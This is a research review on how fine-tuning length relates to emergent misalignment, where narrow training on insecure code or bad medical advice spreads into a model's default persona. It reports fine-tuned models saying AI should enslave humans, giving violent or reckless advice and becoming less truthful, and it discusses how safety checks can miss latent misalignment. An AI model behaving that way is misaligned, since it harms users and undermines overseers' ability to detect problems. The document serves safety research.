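# Training Duration and the Spread of Narrowly Trained Behaviours to a Model's Default Behaviour

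## Narrow training, default behaviour and the ways to measure duration

Developers often fine-tune a language model that already works as a general assistant, training it further on a small, chosen dataset so that it does one job in a particular way. Sometimes the trained behaviour, or a broader, related behaviour, also appears in ordinary conversations unrelated to the dataset. Whether this happens may depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts and how thoroughly the model has learned the job, but researchers have more often held these two factors fixed than varied them.

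The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests outside the training set, as intended. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, where the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice in response to harmless questions. This is called emergent misalignment, which means broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples.

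Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce the effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave two versions of one model an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. In the completion from the version fine-tuned on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the version fine-tuned on insecure code, the speaker went after the person with a gun.

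The effect is less regular than these examples suggest. Betley's group chose its eight main questions after seeing that they gave interesting answers, and Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. When they repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, only two showed the effect with both random seeds (the seed determines the random elements of a run).

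Harmless behaviours can spread too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces GPT-5.5's tendency to use goblin metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which highly rewarded metaphors containing creatures. The goblin metaphors then appeared outside that personality as well. However, most of the experiments concern harmful behaviour, so their evidence about spread in general comes from a lopsided sample.

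### The parts of a fine-tuning run

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the text it should produce. The target response is a string of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th of them when it has the prompt and all the earlier tokens to go on. The usual loss is then

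$$\text{loss} = -(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n),$$

which reaches zero only if the model gives every correct token a probability of one.

A training step is one update of the weights. The examples used to compute it form a batch, and the learning rate sets how large a change the step makes. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step, which researchers can test while training continues.

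Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. LoRA might, for example, add the product of two thin matrices to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. At rank 32, the setting Schreiber and Goldstein used, the thin matrices together hold about 1.6% as many numbers as the full matrix. LoRA limits the form of the change, but the change still applies to every prompt the model receives.

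### The default persona

The default persona is how the assistant behaves when nothing in the prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. A narrow behaviour is one that the data taught in a single subject, format or prompt. The behaviour has spread when it, or something broader but related, appears in the default persona.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant puts a security hole into someone's program without mentioning it, the model should shift towards the sort of character who would do that, and such a character may well behave badly elsewhere. Writing insecure code on request is much weaker evidence of bad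 character, so it should cause less of this shift. One of Betley and colleagues' controls fits this account. They trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class, and the models did not develop broad misalignment of the original kind.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. Lu and colleagues had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and as themselves, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the plain assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The default persona was almost at one end of the main dimension along which the roles differed, near consultants and reviewers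 and far from ghosts and bards. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on another identity. Some ordinary conversations, notably those with emotionally vulnerable users, had the same effect, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. This drift happened within conversations, with the weights unchanged, so the study doesn't measure how many training steps would move the default itself.

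*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides a more direct link to fine-tuning. The experimenters took a small set of persona-related directions that the model already had and removed them from its activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is good evidence that, in that model at least, the misalignment needs a representation that existed before fine-tuning. It makes fast spread conceivable, since the broad character does not have to be built from scratch. But the persona account predicts only which way the default behaviour will move, not how many training steps the move will take.

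Researchers also need a number for how far a behaviour has spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tune a model under one fixed system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and then test it under others. Writing $B(s)$ for how strongly the behaviour shows under prompt $s$, they define narrowness as

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts},$$

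leaving out prompts that ask for the behaviour outright. A behaviour that appears every time under the training prompt and never elsewhere has a narrowness of one. A behaviour that appears everywhere has a narrowness of zero, but so does a behaviour that the model has not learned yet. Any study of duration runs into this problem, because early checkpoints are exactly where the learning is incomplete. Narrowness only means something next to the rate under the training prompt.

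Results also depend on the choice of test prompts. A model can look normal on standard questions but misbehave when the prompt contains cues from its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct form of misalignment.

### Four meanings of "longer training"

When people say that one model has trained longer than another, they may mean that it had more steps, more distinct examples, more repeats of the same examples, or a larger total change in its weights.

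The number of steps in an epoch depends heavily on the batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which comes to 43 steps, counting the last partial batch. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on 10,000 examples of benign chat in batches of four, which comes to 2,500 steps. The chat run had fewer than twice as many examples but about 58 times as many steps.

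Training on more distinct examples usually also means training for more steps, unless the experimenters separate the two. Dubiński and colleagues also ran the chat training with 100 and with 1,000 examples, again for one epoch each. Their larger datasets therefore gave the model both more variety and more updates, and a difference between the runs could come from either.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares models fine-tuned for the same number of steps but with different numbers of passes through the data. The models trained on long worked solutions, one example per step. After 51,200 steps, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three hard reasoning tests when it had made one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% when it had made 32 passes through 1,600. The experiment didn't test whether narrowly trained behaviours spread,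 but it shows that the step count doesn't fully describe how much a model has trained.

| Run | Distinct examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, code | 5,400 | 1 | 128 | 43 |
| Dubiński and colleagues, smallest chat run | 100 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Dubiński and colleagues, largest chat run | 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, no repeats | 51,200 | 1 | 1 | 51,200 |
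| Kopiczko and colleagues, many repeats | 1,600 | 32 | 1 | 51,200 |

The table has no column for the total change in the weights, which depends on the learning rate. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights at the start and $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps. If step $t$ has learning rate $\eta_t$ and moves the weights by $\eta_t u_t$, then

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \lVert u_t \rVert .$$

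When the $u_t$ are all of similar size, which the commonly used Adam family of optimisers roughly ensures, the right-hand side grows in proportion to the number of steps times the average learning rate. By this measure, 43 steps at one learning rate match 430 steps at a tenth of it. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, because steps in different directions partly cancel, and small batches give noisier steps that cancel more. Over the same number of steps, a learning rate that falls to zero along a cosine curve adds up to about half as much as one that stays at its peak. A researcher can therefore shorten a run in this sense without removing any steps. Schreiber and Goldstein did so with GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints OpenAI does not provide, by cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default.

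### When has the model learned the task?

Saturation is the point after which more training barely improves performance on the narrow task. Researchers can find it by checking when the training loss flattens or when held-out skill, meaning performance on task examples kept out of training, levels off. For the insecure-code model, held-out skill is how often it writes insecure code for new requests. The two methods can give quite different steps for saturation.

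Skill often levels off before loss does. A test of insecure code checks only whether the finished program has a security flaw, whereas the loss depends on every token of the target, including variable names and layout. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the model has started to insert a flaw nearly every time. Training still changes the weights during this period, but the skill score hardly moves. If the behaviour spreads then, a researcher who measures duration by skill will conclude that it spread late, while one who uses loss will conclude that the model was still learning.

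As Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the data more in their Olmo3-7B runs, training loss approached zero and loss on held-out examples rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Yet scores on the reasoning tests improved, partly because the model finished more of its answers before the length limit. It finished 24% after one epoch and 89% after 32, and unfinished answers scored zero. The gains stopped at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. Accuracy on the training tokens, usually a poor guide to performance outside the training set, therefore marked the plateau well, whereas stopping when held-out loss rose would have ended training far too soon. It is unclear whether this carries over to a task as simple as writing insecure code, since the reasoning models made most of their gains on much harder problems.

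### What a final checkpoint leaves open

Suppose a study reports that its fine-tuned model does the narrow task 90% of the time and gives misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions. Readers can't tell from these figures when the misalignment appeared. It may have appeared in the first few steps and stayed level, grown as the model learned the task, or appeared only in the last tenth of the run. In the last case, a slightly shorter run would have led the study to report no spread. A null result is also inconclusive, since the model may not have trained for long enough.

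Giving every model the same number of steps doesn't solve this, because models learn at different speeds. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs at a fixed number of steps, eight epochs brought the smaller Qwen3-4B to 96% accuracy on its training tokens and the larger Qwen3-8B to 92%. If models are ranked by how readily they misalign after one epoch, the ranking may partly reflect how well each had learned its training data. Published recipes give little guidance on how long to train. Kopiczko and colleagues list fine-tuning runs of two to 15 epochs and observe that developers mostly report the number as a detail of the recipe without testing it.

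Saved checkpoints are the obvious remedy, though a checkpoint is not quite the same as the end of a shorter run. At step 100 of a 1,000-step run, the learning rate is typically still near its peak, while in a run planned to last 100 steps it has already fallen. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore trained every configuration separately, with its own learning-rate schedule. Saving checkpoints takes far less compute than training separate runs, and most work on the timing of spread relies on them.

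The first of three main possibilities is that a narrowly trained behaviour spreads to the model's default behaviour after the model has mastered the task. Schreiber and Goldstein favour this view because they found that misalignment from insecure code usually began late, when the models could already do most of the coding task. If they are right, early stopping, which means ending the run at a chosen checkpoint before the planned end, can produce a model that has the skill and still has its default persona intact.

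Spread may instead accompany learning all the way, with no window to exploit. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait in the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in a subject absent from training, $p_{\text{out}}$. Across five models and many settings the two rates fell close to a line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

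where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a shorter run bought less spread at the price of less learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report something similar with training loss: in most of their cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell.

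These findings conflict less than they seem to. On the bell-curve scale used by Mukherjee and colleagues, a rise from 95% to 99% on the task is as large as a rise from 50% to 75%. On a chart of plain percentages, the first rise looks like a plateau. Spread that exactly tracked learning on their scale could therefore appear, on such a chart, to begin only after the model had learned the task. This could explain some of the late onsets, but it could hardly explain a case where the default persona stays the same through most of the learning and then changes sharply.

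The remaining possibility is that the spread depends mainly on the training data and little on duration. Betley and colleagues' control with requested insecure code supports this, since changing the wording of the requests changed the result while the code stayed the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment from recasting advice-style training data as coding data, or the reverse, without altering the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that seemingly minor properties of the data strongly affected whether a model became misaligned and how easily it recovered.

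Zhang and colleagues object that many claims about which datasets misalign a model overlook basic training settings such as the learning rate. Two datasets of equal size, used for the same number of training steps, may not be equally easy to learn, so a dataset may seem harmless because the model has only partly learned it. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the two at the same level of skill or loss, which requires checkpoints or runs of several lengths.

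## Checkpoint experiments in which spread follows mastery of the task

Schreiber and Goldstein make the fullest case that a behaviour spreads only after the model has mastered the narrow task. They tested checkpoints saved over the roughly 40 steps of each training run, using 12 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS) with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

### Paired runs and a difference score

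Almost any fine-tuning can disturb a model slightly, so a drop in alignment after training on insecure code doesn't prove that the insecurity caused it. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and compared the results. With two random seeds per model and one pair missing, this gave 23 pairs.

Their main test was a set of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 on each of eight subjects, including deception, power-seeking, obedience and self-preservation. One reads "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". The format also suits base models, which have had only their initial training on text and often don't answer questions reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each completion for alignment from 0 to 10, and the difference score for a pair is

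$$\text{difference} = \text{mean rating (secure)} - \text{mean rating (insecure)},$$

so a positive number means that the insecure-code version is more misaligned. A pair counted as a case of emergent misalignment if the difference was positive and statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two versions were really alike.)

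| Model | Parameters | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
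| The other seven models | 4B to 120B | −1.46 to +0.33 | −0.48 to +0.35 |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds and three showed it with one, for a total of seven affected runs. All of Schreiber and Goldstein's results on when insecure code causes misalignment on this test come from those seven runs.

### The last safe step

For each affected run, they worked backwards from the final checkpoint until they reached one where the secure and insecure versions did not differ significantly. They called this checkpoint safe. To find out what stopping there would cost, they measured how much of the task the model had learned by then. If $C$ is a model's security score on coding problems kept out of training, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code, then

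$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%.$$

The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8, with 93% of the task learned, to step 36, with 98.5%. On average, the model had learned 93% of the task by that point. In five of the seven runs, it had at least 90% of its final skill, the threshold for calling the misalignment avoidable. The other two runs fell below that threshold, but the model had still learned most of the task, since Schreiber and Goldstein report a range of 75% to 100% across the runs.

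They describe this misalignment as emerging "late in training", meaning late relative to learning the task. The average safe checkpoint came only about halfway through the run. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe step was step 8, a fifth of the way through, when the model had seen about 1,024 of its 5,400 examples at 128 per step. A developer who cut only the final tenth of the run would still have ended up with a misaligned model. The word "Overtrained" in their title could also mislead, because these models saw each example at most once and were not trained for unusually long.

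Betley and colleagues also compared the timing of skill and misalignment, but reached the opposite conclusion about early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code, with five seeds each, and tested it every 10 steps. The two sets of models diverged first in their coding. After about 40 steps, the probabilities they gave to misaligned answers also diverged, while their skill at the task was still improving. The pattern reminded Betley's group of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, but their follow-up tests suggested that grokking was not the explanation. They concluded that skill and misalignment were not linked in a way that would make early stopping a simple fix.

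The two studies may differ less in when misalignment appeared than in how much the models had learned by then. Betley and colleagues' charts cover more than 300 steps on a dataset of 6,000 examples, so 40 steps correspond to at most 800 examples, not far from the 1,024 that DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen at its last safe step. By that point the very large DeepSeek model had learned nearly all of the task, while the 32-billion-parameter model still had more to learn. If this comparison is right, early stopping worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 because it learned the task quickly, not because misalignment appeared late. This explanation would not account for the runs that stayed safe until step 36, after about 4,600 examples.

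### What "safe" means here

A non-significant difference can mean that two models behave alike or that the test was too noisy to tell them apart. In the table's final results, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a difference of +1.34 with its first seed, larger than either of Qwen3-235B's differences, but it counts as unaffected because its p-value was 0.205. These figures imply a standard error of about 1.06 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to +3.4. That interval includes both zero and +3.06, the difference DeepSeek-V3.1 showed with the same seed, so a checkpoint with similar data would pass as safe even if its true difference were that large.

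Working backwards from the end makes the problem worse, because a single noisy checkpoint can push the last safe step later. Suppose a model is misaligned from step 12 onwards, the researchers test it every four steps until step 36, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the misalignment. If the seven tests from step 12 onwards are independent, the chance that at least one misses is $1 - 0.8^7$, or 79%, and any miss would make the onset look later than it was. This bias should be small for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose final differences were very large, and larger for Qwen3-30B-Base or Llama-3.1-70B. A stricter method would fix the largest acceptable difference in advance and call a checkpoint safe only if the whole confidence interval lay below it.

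A model can also change before its written answers do. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the first training step on insecure code shifted a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's probabilities for prepared answers towards the misaligned ones, slightly more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material did. When the model wrote its own answers, a judge could not find the expected difference between the two versions even after 375 steps. This is weak evidence that misalignment itself starts at step one, because the effect was small and comes from one model, and the first step on ordinary chat shifted the probabilities in the same direction. It does give a reason not to treat a clean result on judged answers as proof that the model has not changed.

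The sample is also so small that, although five of the seven cases (71%) were avoidable, the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 96%. Even that interval assumes the runs are independent, when four of them come from two models. When Schreiber and Goldstein corrected for testing 23 pairs, the number of affected runs fell from seven to six, though the same two models still showed the effect with both seeds.

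### Larger models misaligned more

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its difference score across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest average difference (+3.74), followed by GPT-4o (+2.38), while the smallest models were near zero. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect may require a minimum model capacity, since consistent cases occurred only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

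There are reasons to doubt the threshold. The comparison covers 13 models, and only two of the open ones were consistently affected, so a couple of points could account for most of the correlation. Schreiber and Goldstein list this as a limitation, and add that the correlation may reflect differences between model families. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so its position on the chart is an estimate. Both of the consistently affected open models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters handles any given token, whereas the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models use all of theirs. Counting only active parameters would put the models in a different order.

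Betley and colleagues' results support the general trend, with insecure code causing more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. But a cut-off at 200 billion parameters can't hold for narrow training in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on harmful written advice, that gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time. The coding model of the same size, fine-tuned on insecure code, did so 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. Insecure code seems to be a weak way to misalign a small model, and size matters less when the data is more potent.

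Schreiber and Goldstein could measure the onset of misalignment mostly in very large models, which learn quickly. The small models that did not become misaligned within 40 steps might have done so in a longer run.

### Truthfulness and the two learning patterns

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested every checkpoint on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Training on insecure code lowered truthfulness in 13 runs, nearly twice as many as showed misalignment on the sentence-completion test. Only five runs showed both problems, so a developer who checks for one can easily miss the other.

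In 11 of the 13 runs, the model learned the task first and became less truthful afterwards, a pattern called Solve-Then-Generalize. Stopping training at the last safe step avoided the loss of truthfulness and kept an average of 99% of the skill.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step for truthfulness | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 12 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 8 | 100% |
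| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | first | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 3 | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | second | 40 | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | first | 36 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | first | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 32 | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | first | 31 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | second | 20 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | second | 36 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 36 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | first | 40 | 100% |

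The two failures follow a pattern Schreiber and Goldstein call Generalize-First, in which the model seems to learn something general, such as a tendency to deceive, with insecure code as one instance of it. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost truthfulness as it learned to write insecure code (the two scores had a correlation of 0.89), and at its last safe step it still had 94% of the task to learn. Llama-3.1-70B's last safe checkpoint was at step 12, before it had made any progress on the task. Stopping early can't help in such cases, because the model never has the skill without the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest trying a lower learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o, but they didn't test it on these two runs. They regard the two patterns as ends of a spectrum, with some models in between.

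Both models that failed with one seed succeeded with the other. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was safe until step 20 with the first seed but only until step 3 with the second, on the same kind of data. So the pattern isn't a fixed property of a model, or of a model and a dataset together. Schreiber and Goldstein say that what determines the pattern is an open question, and they would like to be able to predict it. Until someone can, a developer can find out which pattern a run follows only by testing its checkpoints.

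The task progress column also raises a doubt about the security score. Eight of the 13 entries are exactly 100%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100% by step 8 with its second seed. After that, the score could not register further learning, although most of the training was still to come. The model may have had nothing more to learn. But if the loss was still falling, some of what looks like training past mastery is ordinary learning that the score misses, and "kept 99% of the skill" is easier to achieve than it sounds. Tracking training loss at the same checkpoints would help to distinguish these possibilities.

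The ceiling also weakens another piece of Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence. In the affected runs, truthfulness moved closely with task progress (the median correlation was 0.85), while alignment on the sentence-completion test had almost no correlation with it. They take this to mean that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task change first, with truthfulness closer to insecure code than general alignment is. But a score that has stopped moving can't correlate with anything that changes later. The timing doesn't fit the idea well either. In the 11 runs where stopping worked, truthfulness stayed intact until step 28 on average, while the last safe step for alignment averaged around step 20, about halfway. These averages cover different sets of runs, so they don't refute the idea, but its main remaining support is the number of runs that lost truthfulness.

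### Reckless medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice to see whether the pattern held outside coding. They expected this to be a harder test because some questions in the sentence-completion test are about harm and safety, a subject close to bad medical advice.

All 12 models, including the 4-billion-parameter one, became misaligned almost immediately. No model had a safe checkpoint after step 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none at all. Average task progress at the last safe step was 38.6%, and early stopping never preserved 90% of task progress.

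| Model | Last safe step, alignment | Loss progress | Last safe step, truthfulness | Loss progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 52.6% | 4 | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | none | – | none | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 51.1% | 20 | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 72.4% | 4 | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 5.4% | 32 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 24.6% | 40 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 19.5% | 32 | 100% |
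| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30.9% | no decline | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1 | 4.4% | no decline | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 4 | 51.9% | no decline | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3 | 49.2% | no decline | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 62.2% | no decline | – |

Schreiber and Goldstein compare the 38.6% from the medical runs with the 93% from the coding runs, but the coding figure is progress on a test of skill, while the medical figure is the share of the run's total fall in training loss. A model that had completed half of its loss reduction by step 4 may already have been giving reckless advice most of the time. The medical result therefore doesn't support the claim that 90% of the skill was kept, because the models never reached 90% of the loss reduction while still safe, and nobody knows how much of the skill they had. The difference in steps still holds, since the latest safe step in the medical runs was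 step 4 and the earliest in the coding runs was step 8.

Only seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and four of these still had a safe checkpoint after 90% of the loss reduction. Schreiber and Goldstein report four of six, or 67%, but they leave out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had no safe checkpoint. Including it gives four of seven, or 57%. As an example of how such a model could be used, they describe a tool for training medical students that would have to give convincing bad advice on request but grade the students' answers honestly. Early stopping might make this possible, but the same model would probably already be misaligned on the sentence-completion test, so it would be a poor choice for other uses.

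The medical runs also weaken the claim that closeness in meaning decides what changes first. Reckless medical advice is full of false statements, so one would expect it to damage truthfulness early, but truthfulness mostly changed late or not at all. Schreiber and Goldstein never measured closeness, so they could explain either order, in this case by saying that the advice is even closer to questions about harm. How much of the early misalignment counts as spread is also debatable. A model that recommends something dangerous when completing a sentence about human safety may just be doing what it was trained to do, in a slightly different format.

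### Early-stopped models under adversarial prompts

A model may look normal at its safe checkpoint because the misalignment never formed, or because ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to distinguish these explanations using DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. They compared the original model, the version trained on secure code, the early-stopped version and the fully trained version under six conditions. One condition had no system prompt, one had a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, and four had prompts intended to draw out misalignment. Those four prompts told the model to be malicious or evil, or referred to insecure or secure code. Across 11,520 completions, they measured the share that the judge rated 3 or lower.

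When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, about a quarter of the way from the control trained on secure code (36%) to the fully trained model (74%). When prompts mentioned code, it gave misaligned completions less often than the control, at 36% to 45% against 60% to 64%. The control never saw the insecure examples, so the failures on these prompts look more like the general fragility of a fine-tuned model than hidden misalignment from the insecure code.

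Early stopping worked less well in Qwen3-235B, where Schreiber and Goldstein accept that it only suppressed the misalignment. On the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped version gave 43% to 48% misaligned completions, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the control. By that measure, about three quarters of the increase over the control was already present at a checkpoint that had passed as safe. Schreiber and Goldstein compare this weakness to one that other researchers found in inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour and leaves it out in use. If the checkpoint already contained most of the misalignment in a form that prompts could bring out, the underlying change came before the misalignment appeared under ordinary prompts. This result comes from one of only two models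 tested this way, which were the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds.

The controls in this experiment also show a problem with the difference score. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code gave misaligned completions 22% of the time without any adversarial prompt. A checkpoint counts as "safe" if the test can't distinguish it from such a control, so it may still behave quite differently from the original model. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can hide harm that both kinds of training cause. For a developer, the right comparison is with the original model, because users will notice if fine-tuning has made the model worse, whichever dataset is responsible.

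### Is the misalignment an avoidable artefact?

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment "is not inevitable; it is preventable". Where early stopping loses more than a tenth of the skill, they say developers should accept the loss and put alignment ahead of a marginal gain in capability. That is reasonable for the coding runs, in which even the worst cases kept most of the skill, but it doesn't help with the medical runs or the two Generalize-First cases, where stopping in time could mean losing most of the skill the training was meant to teach.

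Their remedy also requires checkpoints, which many developers can't get. For GPT-4o, they tried to imitate checkpoints by splitting the dataset and training on one piece after another. They gave up because small pieces produced no measurable change and large ones went past the transition in a single step. They estimate that proper checkpoints would have let them avoid 95% to 100% of GPT-4o's misalignment, but acknowledge that they are extrapolating from the open models. They ask companies that sell fine-tuning to release intermediate checkpoints and add automatic checks for misalignment during training. They also acknowledge that their evidence is limited because GPT-4o is the only closed model, the training covers two subjects, and a single judge model produced the main ratings. When they had GPT-4.1-mini rate 100 of the same completions, its agreement with Claude Haiku 4.5 fell just short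 of the usual standard, though Haiku was highly consistent with itself.

Other groups have found mixed evidence on whether training and misalignment can be separated in this way. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and found no run that was clearly better aligned than another at an equal or lower training loss. This result resembles the medical runs more than the coding runs, and the financial and medical datasets both consist of harmful advice.

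Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code for more than one epoch and found that the probability of misaligned choices levelled off. This is evidence against training past mastery as the cause, since further training should then have made misalignment worse. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its method penalises changes in a chosen set of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. This held misalignment down for one epoch, but the misalignment came back when training continued for several epochs with the penalty still in place. The difference may come from the penalty, which blocks the easiest route to misalignment and perhaps leaves a slower one open. Without such a penalty, most of the misalignment from insecure code seems to develop within the first epoch, which is also where Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints lie.

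## Checkpoint experiments in which spread comes early, and reinforcement learning runs

The late onsets all came from models trained on insecure code. With other data, misalignment can start within the first few per cent of a run. Park, Chauhan and Liu (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9,986 medical examples or 7,444 mathematical ones, and tested a checkpoint every two steps. They did six LoRA runs, using normal, mild and strong versions of each subject that differed in how bad the answers were. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" (actively trying to harm or manipulate people), hallucination (making up facts) and coherence.

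With bad medical data, malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, which Park and colleagues report as 3–4% of training. By step 20, the average evil score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. The score stayed near zero with the normal data, so medical fine-tuning alone was not the cause. With bad mathematical data, malicious answers began only at steps 160 to 186 and stayed very rare, with scores below 0.75%.

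The lengths of the runs suggest how many examples the models had seen when malicious answers began. The runs had 210 to 281 checkpoints, or about 420 to 562 steps. One pass through nine tenths of each dataset in batches of 16 would take 419 steps for mathematics and 562 for medicine, which matches those lengths almost exactly. If that was the setup, malicious answers began after about 220 to 260 medical examples or 2,600 to 3,000 mathematical ones.

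Spread began only 3% of the way through the run, but the model may already have learned most of the bad medical advice by then, from 250 examples. Park and colleagues did not track how well it had learned to give that advice, so their result doesn't contradict the view that spread follows mastery. It does show that a run of a common length, one pass through 10,000 examples, can be far too long to leave a model's default persona unchanged.

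### Fabrication as a warning sign

In the medical runs, hallucination rose from step 2, before any malicious answers appeared, and peaked at a score of about 95. Park and colleagues suggest that fabrication is easier to learn than malice because alignment training only suppresses a model's habit of repeating the many false and unverified claims it picked up in initial training, whereas malice requires undoing a heavily trained safety constraint. They propose that developers monitor hallucination during fine-tuning and intervene when it rises.

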